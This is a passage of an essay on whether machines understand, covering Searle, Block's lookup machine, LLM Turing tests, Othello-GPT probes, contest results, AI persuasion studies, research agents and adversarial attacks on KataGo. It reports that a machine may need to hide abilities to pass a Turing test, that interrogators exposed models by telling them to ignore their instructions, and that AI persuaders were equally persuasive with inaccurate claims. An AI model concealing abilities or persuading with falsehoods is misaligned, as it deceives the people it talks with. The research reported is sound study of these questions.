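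Chess is also unlike many other tasks. Both programs can calculate exactly what position a move will produce, because the rules are fixed. A doctor choosing a drug has no rules that predict precisely how a patient will respond. Chess players can also see the whole position, whereas a doctor may not know what else the patient is taking. Searle pointed out that this complete information makes chess trivial in game theory, and that it is difficult only because there are so many positions.

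The goal of chess is also given in advance, and a computer can check at once whether it has achieved it, so AlphaZero could learn from millions of games without human supervision. Go shares all these features. Hsu wrote in 1999 that Go might stay beyond computers in the near future, but AlphaZero's predecessors had mastered it by 2017. People have since found ways to beat some strong Go programs. In conversation, by contrast, no rule book lists the permitted replies, neither speaker knows everything that matters, and people often disagree about which reply was best.

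## What a program that converses well must contain

Searle assumed that someone could write a rule book for Chinese conversation, but he didn't work out what it would have to contain. The simplest rule book would be a list of ready-made replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that uses such a list and argued that it could converse as well as a person without any intelligence. But nobody could store a list that long, so a real program that converses well must contain something else.

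### Block's lookup machine

Block imagined a large team of clever programmers who go through every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which at least one side always responds sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A person then types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

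This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of the pun and put it on the list. He compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he doesn't need to be good at chess.

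Block wrote that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if they owe it to their parents' efforts. AlphaZero is closer to such a machine than to the lookup machine, since nobody had thought of its moves in advance.

Block's conclusion is weaker than Searle's. He argued only that good answers are not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objected that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows it isn't intelligent. Block had already considered that a list of replies finished last year might give the machine away, because it would have no sensible reply to a question about this week's news. He answered that the programmers could make the machine imitate an intelligent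 castaway who had heard no news for 25 years.

### Why a list of answers is not enough

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates how long the list would be for a fairly short conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ sequences of two words, and (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole reply, the list would fill 10³²⁰ universes. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but if only one in 10³⁰⁰ were worth storing, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms.

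Block knew that the list would be enormous. He started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He argued that this didn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only had to be logically possible. He also suggested shortening the list by using only the 850 words of Basic English, for example, or adding some of ELIZA's tricks. But 850 words still allow about 10²⁹³ sequences of 100 words, and Block admitted that such reductions only postpone the problem.

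His reply is good against people who define intelligence by behaviour. It also means we can learn very little about real machines from the lookup machine, because real machines have to fit inside the universe.

Choi makes a related argument about the rule book in Searle's room. Someone could ask the room in Chinese to add any two numbers. There are infinitely many pairs, so a finite book can't list all the answers. It has to contain a method, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying.

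The argument works even if the interrogator has limited time and asks only about numbers that people can add. A patient person can add two 40-digit numbers in a few minutes, using a method that fits on a page. There are about 10⁸⁰ such pairs, so a list of their sums would need about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe.

Choi uses this contrast to define knowing. A system memorises if its description has to get longer as it gives more answers. It knows a subject if a description of fixed length can produce an unlimited number of correct answers. He measures this with a quantity he calls intelligence density:

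I = log N / C

A system's density is log₂(N)/C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its description in bits. A table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, so its density is log₂(100)/700, or about 0.01. A table's density falls towards zero as the table grows, while the density of a general method rises without limit because N grows and C stays the same. By this standard, a circuit that adds numbers up to a certain length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers require a bigger circuit. This seems too strict, since nobody can add numbers of unlimited length in their head either.

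Choi concludes that the rule book itself knows, whereas the systems reply attributes understanding to the whole room. He also thinks this refutes Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, at least for subjects with definite right answers. But he treats meaning as whatever arrangement of operations produces correct outputs, and Searle never denied that the room's outputs were correct. Choi's argument is more convincing as a claim about the contents of the book. The book has to generalise, producing good answers to questions nobody anticipated.

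Block doubted that the ability to generalise would be enough for intelligence. He imagined a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It needs no list of replies, and it could keep going for a decade by solving the same equations. Block thought it would be calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy. A functionalist would disagree, because the simulation would also reproduce whatever organisation makes the philosopher's reasoning work. A program that converses well must generalise, but that doesn't settle whether it understands.

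### A Turing test with language models

Researchers can now use language models to test part of what Searle supposed. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. After five minutes, the interrogator decided which was human. Interrogators who could only guess would choose the machine about half the time.

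The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. They took turns as interrogator and as the human being questioned, and played 1,023 games. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Some of the models received only minimal instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

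Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and conversations of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human:

| Machine | Instructions | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | – |
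| GPT-5 | Persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 17% |

When given a persona, all three models passed, meaning that interrogators were not significantly better than chance at telling them from people. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen point out that the test measures how well a participant fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and a machine can fit that idea better than many humans do.

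The five-minute games only partly test Searle's supposition, because he imagined a room that nobody could tell from a native speaker, however long or cleverly they questioned it. The interrogators were not experts and had no reward for being right. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions. They were often more accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a machine may have to hide some of its abilities to pass.

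ELIZA's results are also a reason for caution, because a short conversation reveals little about how a machine produces its replies. Block describes ELIZA as a program of about 200 lines that looks for words such as "father" and turns the user's statements into questions. It still passed for human in 23% of the five-minute games, sometimes because interrogators thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. The language models did much better when they had a persona, but researchers still have to examine their internal workings to learn how they produce their replies.

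### Reading a board from a network's numbers

Some sceptics think that language models are close to being real versions of Block's machine, because they have learned which words tend to follow which others without grasping what the words describe. The training task seems to support this view, since developers reward a model only for predicting the next token. But a network might predict better if it had an accurate picture of what the words describe. Researchers used the board game Othello as a simple way to test whether a network forms such a picture.

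In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several parts of the board, and the legal moves depend on the whole position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. The model received only the names of the squares where players had put their discs, without the rules or a view of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a version with 25 million parameters trained on random legal moves makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, though it has not learned which moves are good.

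The model cannot have memorised all the games. If players had only five legal moves to choose from each turn, there would be nearly 100 trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and Freeborn notes that the model is also very accurate on games that were not in its training data. But it might still rely on some shortcut that has nothing to do with the position of the discs. To find out, researchers used a probe, which is a second, much simpler program that tries to work out the board from the numbers inside the first one:

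1. They run Othello-GPT on part of a game and record the numbers that one of its layers produces.
2. They replay the same moves on a real board, so they know what is on each square.
3. They train the probe to predict the contents of each square from the recorded numbers.
4. They test the probe on games that it hasn't seen.

If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the board. Li and colleagues got better results from a non-linear probe than from a linear one. A non-linear probe can combine the numbers in complicated ways, whereas a linear probe only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, if a layer produces the numbers 3, −1 and 2, and a linear probe's weights for a certain square are 1, 0 and 2, the probe's score for that square is (3 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (2 × 2) = 7. Real layers produce many more numbers, but the score is calculated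 the same way. Success with a linear probe is more convincing, because a complicated probe might be computing the board position itself.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Earlier probes were trained to detect whether it was black or white, but the network stores discs as "mine" or "yours". This makes sense because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

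A successful probe shows that the information is in the network but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues gave the same warning about the chess concepts they found in AlphaZero. To test whether Othello-GPT used its board information, Li and colleagues changed the numbers inside it while it was running. The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains the procedure. The researchers looked for a small change to the numbers that would slightly change the probe's reading of the board, for instance by switching the colour of one disc. They made the change, let the network finish its calculation, and checked which moves it predicted. These moves were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves the network had received still led to the original one. Nanda and colleagues did the same thing more simply, by adding and subtracting fixed lists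 of numbers.

The network therefore seems to work in two steps, first updating its record of the board and then using that record to find legal moves. It may not always do this, since Nanda and colleagues found hints that it uses several mechanisms near the end of a game. But it uses an internal model to handle new cases, so it meets the definition of functional understanding for one very narrow subject. Freeborn also uses Othello-GPT to illustrate his account of understanding.

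Searle could object that it is the researchers who interpret the numbers as a board. He would be partly right, since the same numbers would fit any other game with the same structure. But changing the numbers has the same effect however anyone interprets them. Othello is a much easier case than ordinary language, because a list of moves determines the board exactly, while a description of a street leaves out almost everything in it.

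### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use similar research to argue that large language models do more than match patterns of words. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player", and tracks changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a general rule.

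Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern in the numbers it computes, which they call a feature, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is the bridge's name, a phrase such as "the colored bridge in SF", a description in another language or a picture. It responds most strongly only to input about that particular bridge, so it isn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. The model has millions of other features, including one for transport infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries and wormholes.

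Sceptics can say that such a feature is only a useful statistic, since any system that learns to predict text about the world will probably contain numbers that correlate with things in the world. So the researchers also tested whether the feature affects what the model writes. They fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model would normally have said that it was an AI and had no physical form, but it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour.

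The bizarre reply also illustrates why many philosophers think that someone has a concept only if there is a difference between using it correctly and incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz mention an argument that training can create this difference. Training strengthens a feature because it helps the model predict text about the bridge, so tracking the bridge becomes the feature's function, and responding to something else becomes a mistake. Dretske's view of content seems to support this argument, but Searle's does not.

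Othello-GPT's record of the board is a small example of tracking the state of a world. The best evidence for principled understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's introduction comes from a phenomenon called grokking. For a long time, a network seems only to memorise its training examples and does badly on new ones. Then it suddenly starts getting new cases right. At about the same time, its internal workings usually become simpler, perhaps because it has replaced a long list of answers with a short method. If so, a single network can start out like LOOK-UP, the table of falling objects, and end up like EQUATION.

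In large language models, researchers look for such methods by tracing how features affect one another between a question and its answer. They call a group of connected features a circuit. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models have circuits that support symbolic reasoning in several steps and represent the intermediate results internally. Nobody designed the networks to have these circuits, and the training task doesn't explicitly require them.

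The same research gives sceptics some support. According to Beckmann and Queloz, language models memorise parts of their training text word for word, learn which short sequences of words are common, and use rules of thumb based on superficial correlations. These mechanisms keep operating after a model develops more sophisticated ones. A correct answer might therefore come from a general method, a remembered sentence or several rough shortcuts that happen to agree. This may be why GPT-4 decoded messages much more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence.

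The bridge and the Othello board therefore don't show that language models understand everything they can discuss, even in the functional sense. People rely on habit and memory as well as principles, but Beckmann and Queloz think models differ from people in how many unlike mechanisms they use at once. They suggest asking which mechanism performs a particular task, instead of whether language models in general understand. This is sensible, but it makes the question much harder to answer, because the features researchers have identified explain only a small part of what a large model does.

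### Searle's answer about neural networks

In his review of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, Searle said of neural networks much what he had told the Churchlands, that a symbol-manipulating machine can do all the same computations. This time he attributed it to the Church–Turing thesis, which he called a mathematical result. The thesis is a claim about what counts as computation, and nobody can prove it the way mathematicians prove theorems. But Searle didn't need it here, because the neural networks behind language models run on ordinary digital computers.

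Suppose Searle sits in his room and carries out Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, without knowing what they are for. He receives a list of symbols, multiplies and adds a great many numbers, and hands out another symbol. He doesn't learn that there is a board, let alone which discs are on it. But a researcher with a probe could read the whole position from his scratch paper. If she changed the right numbers without his noticing, his next symbol would be a legal move on the altered board.

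Searle's answer does not count against functional understanding, because the model of the board is present whether a computer or a man with a pencil does the arithmetic. The probe detects a record of the discs but does not show whether anything is aware of them.

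## Where machines beat unaided people and where they fail differently

Having an internal model doesn't by itself make a machine better than people. Othello-GPT almost always makes legal moves, but so does anyone who has learned the rules. To find out whether a machine is better, researchers have to compare it with people on the same task, which is hard because the two rarely work under the same conditions.

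### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, people and machines do the same task with the same time and tools, and the people have a good reason to try hard. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems, developers should state how many people took part, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the machine's. If developers have no human results, they should explain why a comparison wasn't appropriate or feasible.

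In the five hours a person spends on a problem, a computer can run hundreds of copies of a program at once. An equal time limit is the right standard for someone who only needs an answer by the end of the day. It is less informative for someone who wants to know whether the machine reasons better, because the machine may simply have made more attempts.

### Programming and mathematics contests

Contests meet most of these conditions. The organisers set the problems and the time limit, the contestants want to win, and graders can check the answers. Here are four recent results:

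| Contest | Human contestants | Best human result | Machine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 (programming) | 139 university teams | At most 11 of 12 problems | 12 of 12 (OpenAI), 10 of 12 (Google) |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 (programming) | 12 finalists | 4,300 points | 8,300 points (OpenAI) |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2026 (programming) | Nearly 400 school students | 498.27 of 600 | 535.4 of 600 (a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron) |
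| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 666 students under 20 | Full marks (7 students) | Full marks (Huawei and Xiaohongshu) |

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), three students share one computer for five hours, and a solution counts only if it passes every hidden test. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that its system worked under the same conditions and would have come first. The system could run its code but had no internet access, according to Willison (2025). *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how several copies of Google's Gemini proposed and tested solutions, then improved them after comparing all the attempts. Gemini solved one problem that no university team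 solved but missed two that at least one team solved. The organisers confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

The AtCoder result is more striking because the 12 finalists were among the best competitive programmers in the world. A year earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the division where contestants compete for the best score on an open-ended problem. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem for that division that should have favoured people, and OpenAI's system won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It then solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*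 (2026) notes that it failed several times at the two hardest problems and needed about three hours to solve the first of them. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the finalists could still win a cash prize if one of them beat the machine and came first.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, explain in more detail how a machine can win such a contest. Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and they get partial credit for programs that handle only some of the cases. The general version of the researchers' method uses these 50 submissions as follows:

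1. The language model writes up to 200 programs for a problem and discards those that don't work.
2. A selection procedure picks up to ten programs that differ as much as possible from one another. It sorts the remaining programs into groups around these ten and submits the most promising one from each group.
3. The official grading system scores each submission.
4. The model receives the scores and some of the best programs so far, and writes another 200. It goes through five rounds in all.

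To choose programs that differ, the procedure gives each candidate c a score based on how similar it is to each program z that it has already picked:

score(c) = smallest value of [1 − similarity(c, z)]

It then picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose it has already picked two programs. A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them scores 0.1, because it is nearly a copy of one of them. A candidate with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.5, so the procedure picks that one. This avoids wasting submissions on ten versions of the same idea.

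As with Deep Blue, much of the machine's advantage comes from the number of possibilities it can try. On the 2025 problems, the researchers' larger model averaged 304 points out of 600 with a single attempt at each problem and 502 with all five rounds. Human contestants could also submit 50 programs, but no student could write 200 programs before deciding which ten to submit.

For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues adapted the model and the method to the contest and ran the system under the human contestants' time, internet and submission limits. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. The best human score, 498.27, is official, and Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports it.

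The mathematics result shows only that the machines matched the best students, because nobody can score more than full marks. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to answer within a time limit. The organisers graded the answers, but the scores come from the companies' own announcements. The contest also compares machines with talented teenagers rather than professional mathematicians.

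### Persuading people

Programs and proofs are unusually easy to score because they are either right or wrong. Persuasion has no right answer, but researchers can measure how far someone's opinion moves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with either a person or a language model arguing for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared how much these ratings changed with how much they changed among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

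The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose which proposals everyone would discuss.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
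| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance.

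The AI's main advantage was speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted comparison is more relevant to a campaign choosing whom to employ, because the campaign has no reason to slow the machine down. The restricted comparison is the better test of whether the AI argues more skilfully than a champion debater, and in it the two argued equally well.

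The experiments also measured persuasion, not accuracy. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A machine or a person could therefore do well on this test with a poor grasp of the subject.

In another experiment, the AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising small amounts of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

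Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a canvasser on the doorstep or a trusted friend might do better.

### Research without a set answer

Contest organisers choose the problem and decide what counts as solving it. Researchers often have to make these decisions themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make them. An agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser and a computer for running programs.

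The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had about six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate funds for experiments. It could search the web, but the answers weren't there. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference submission.

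The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One reviewer called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half the money available for the language model.

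Each agent could use a second copy of the model to review its draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same problems.

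This shows that the agents fell short of a publishable paper, but not exactly how they compare with people. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the reviewers objected to basic matters, such as whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, so bias probably doesn't explain much of the result.

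Kirgis and colleagues contrast their results with experiments in which agents improve a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. An agent can see from the score straight away whether a change helped, but on an open-ended question it has to judge whether a line of research is worth continuing.

### The Go programs that lost to a ring of stones

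The research agents failed at a hard task that few people can do well. Other machines fail at tasks that look easy, and critics often treat these failures as better evidence that the machines don't understand. One of the best examples comes from Go, where programs have been stronger than any person for years.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports training a program to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. The trained program doesn't play Go especially well. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

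The trick worked in more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any person. It could still work when KataGo searched as many as ten million steps for each move, compared with AlphaZero's 800 in training. Deeper search probably helped so little because the same network still evaluated the positions, and its evaluations of rings were wrong. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

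KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacking program that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, again by surrounding a ring. The developer added examples from that attack too, but another program made larger, oblong rings and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. A different attack got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The defences made the attacks somewhat less successful but did not remove the weakness.

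A person who understands the rule about captures can apply it to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo had apparently learned something that usually agrees with the rule but fails for some shapes, which is a gap in its functional understanding of Go. It still seems to have some functional understanding of the game, because it beats the best players in positions that nobody has seen before.

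The contest between KataGo and its attackers was also unequal, because the attacking program could practise as often as necessary against an opponent that never changed. No human champion has faced this, so nobody knows how many such weaknesses people have. But people learn during a match, so a professional who lost two games to the same trick would be on guard in the third. KataGo will stay vulnerable to it until someone retrains the program.

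### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Language models can have similar gaps. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but made far more mistakes when they had to recognise, produce or edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled in a missing word in such a poem with one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

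Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a teacher can test whether a student understands a concept with only a few questions because people tend to misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can explain a rhyme scheme clearly can nearly always recognise a rhyme. If machines misunderstand things in ways that people don't, the same questions may not reveal it, and high marks on an exam designed for people are weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

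Developers have since replaced the models in this study. Newer ones often work through intermediate steps before answering, which gives them a chance to notice a bad rhyme. But the agents in the research experiments, which used models from 2026, showed a similar gap. They identified serious flaws in their own papers but did not fix them, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit in the agents' instructions.

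### The Tower of Hanoi

Another well-known study from 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

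The models did well with few discs, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to use less intermediate working as the puzzles approached that point, although they had room for more. The models failed at about the same size even when the researchers gave them a correct procedure to follow. This last result looks especially damaging because computers are supposed to be good at following procedures.

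Critics objected to the design. The researchers required the models to write out every move, and the longest solutions would have exceeded the limit on answer length. Some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river in a small boat, had no solution, but the researchers still counted the models as failing. Models did well with 15 discs when a critic asked them to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves.

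The limit on length doesn't explain everything, since the models were already failing at about ten discs, when a full list of moves would have fitted. But a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the models had no method. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. The probability of a perfect solution for n discs is then

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

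If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake is about 97% for five discs, 36% for ten, and practically zero for 15. A person who had to recite a thousand moves without pencil and paper would probably fail too, though she might well notice that she had lost her place.

The result also matters less for current systems, which can usually write and run programs. A program for the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines, and the systems that win programming contests solve much harder problems. Whether this answers the original criticism depends on which tools a fair comparison should allow. Solving the puzzle with a program shows that the whole system can do it, but not that the language model can reliably carry out a thousand steps by itself.

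### What strange errors show about understanding

Keller and Eisenmann think that Shojaee and colleagues, among others, infer from a specific failure that a whole ability is missing. This inference makes sense only if an ability is either completely present or completely absent. Keller and Eisenmann point out that such abilities come in degrees and vary a lot even among people.

An error can easily mislead people about what a model lacks. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of what other people believe, for instance by asking what someone would expect to find in a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The right answer is chocolate, unless the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed when the bag was transparent, and the psychologist Tomer Ullman took such failures as evidence that language models don't really represent beliefs. Other researchers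 later found that many of these errors disappeared when they spelled out what a person can see through a transparent bag. In those cases, the model seems to have lacked a fact about bags rather than the idea that people have beliefs.

Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model may represent whether a statement is true and still give a wrong answer. In Llama-3-8B, a small language model, researchers used a linear probe, like the ones for Othello, to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The usual caution about probes applies here too.

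People also make systematic errors on easy questions. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10p. The answer is 5p, because a 10p ball would make the total £1.20. Few would conclude that these people don't understand addition. They can add but answered without checking, and most see the mistake when someone points it out.

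Some errors are still stronger evidence of a gap in understanding than others. A mistake that a person can correct and avoid in similar cases is weak evidence about what she understands. The KataGo results are more serious because the weakness remained after two rounds of retraining aimed at removing it. The best evidence for a gap in functional understanding is a failure that persists across many similar cases and doesn't depend on the wording, the length of the answer or a missing fact. Even then, it is evidence only about a particular subject, such as captures in Go.

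Errors are even weaker evidence about conscious understanding, since Searle's conclusion doesn't depend on how well the room answers. Anyone who thinks strange errors reveal a lack of awareness should also count their disappearance as evidence of awareness, but few critics who cite such errors would accept that.

Strange errors are a bigger problem for people deciding whether to rely on a machine. A machine can make fewer mistakes than a person even though its worst ones are much more serious. Suppose a person translates 1,000 medicine labels and makes 20 mistakes, all minor misspellings. A machine translates the same labels and makes only five mistakes, but one changes "once a day" to "eleven times a day". A hospital would have good reason to prefer the person. It might prefer the machine if someone could reliably catch that kind of error, but this is harder when people don't know what kinds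 to expect.

Averages can also mislead when somebody else chooses the cases. The rings that defeat KataGo almost never appear in its ordinary games against people, so its results make it look unbeatable, but an opponent who knows about them can set them up in game after game.

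## Whether consciousness is needed for high performance

People are conscious when they play chess, argue, diagnose illnesses and write programs. Machines now do some of these things better, and the usual explanations of how they do so don't involve awareness. This raises the puzzle of what consciousness contributes when people do them. Searle's argument adds to the puzzle because he assumed that a room with no understanding of Chinese could answer as well as a native speaker.

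### A dilemma about conscious understanding

If conscious understanding makes no difference to behaviour, then no test could detect it, as the dispute over other minds showed, and it is hard to see how it could have evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that natural selection works on what organisms do. An animal that flees from a predator survives whether or not it feels afraid.

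If conscious understanding does make a difference to performance, a machine without it should do worse than people at something, and nobody could write the perfect rule book that Searle imagined.

A zombie, an imaginary creature that acts like a person but feels nothing, illustrates the first possibility. When it stubs its toe, it swears and hops about but feels no pain. If someone asks whether it is conscious, it says yes. In the version David Chalmers made famous in the 1990s, the zombie is also physically identical to a person, and many philosophers doubt that such a being is possible. But the dilemma requires only something that behaves like a person, as Searle's room does in conversation.

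The zombie example also shows why the idea that consciousness has no effects is odd. When a zombie complains that its toe hurts, the complaint has causes, but pain isn't one of them. If consciousness had no effects in people either, it wouldn't cause anything they say about it, including the claim that it has no effects.

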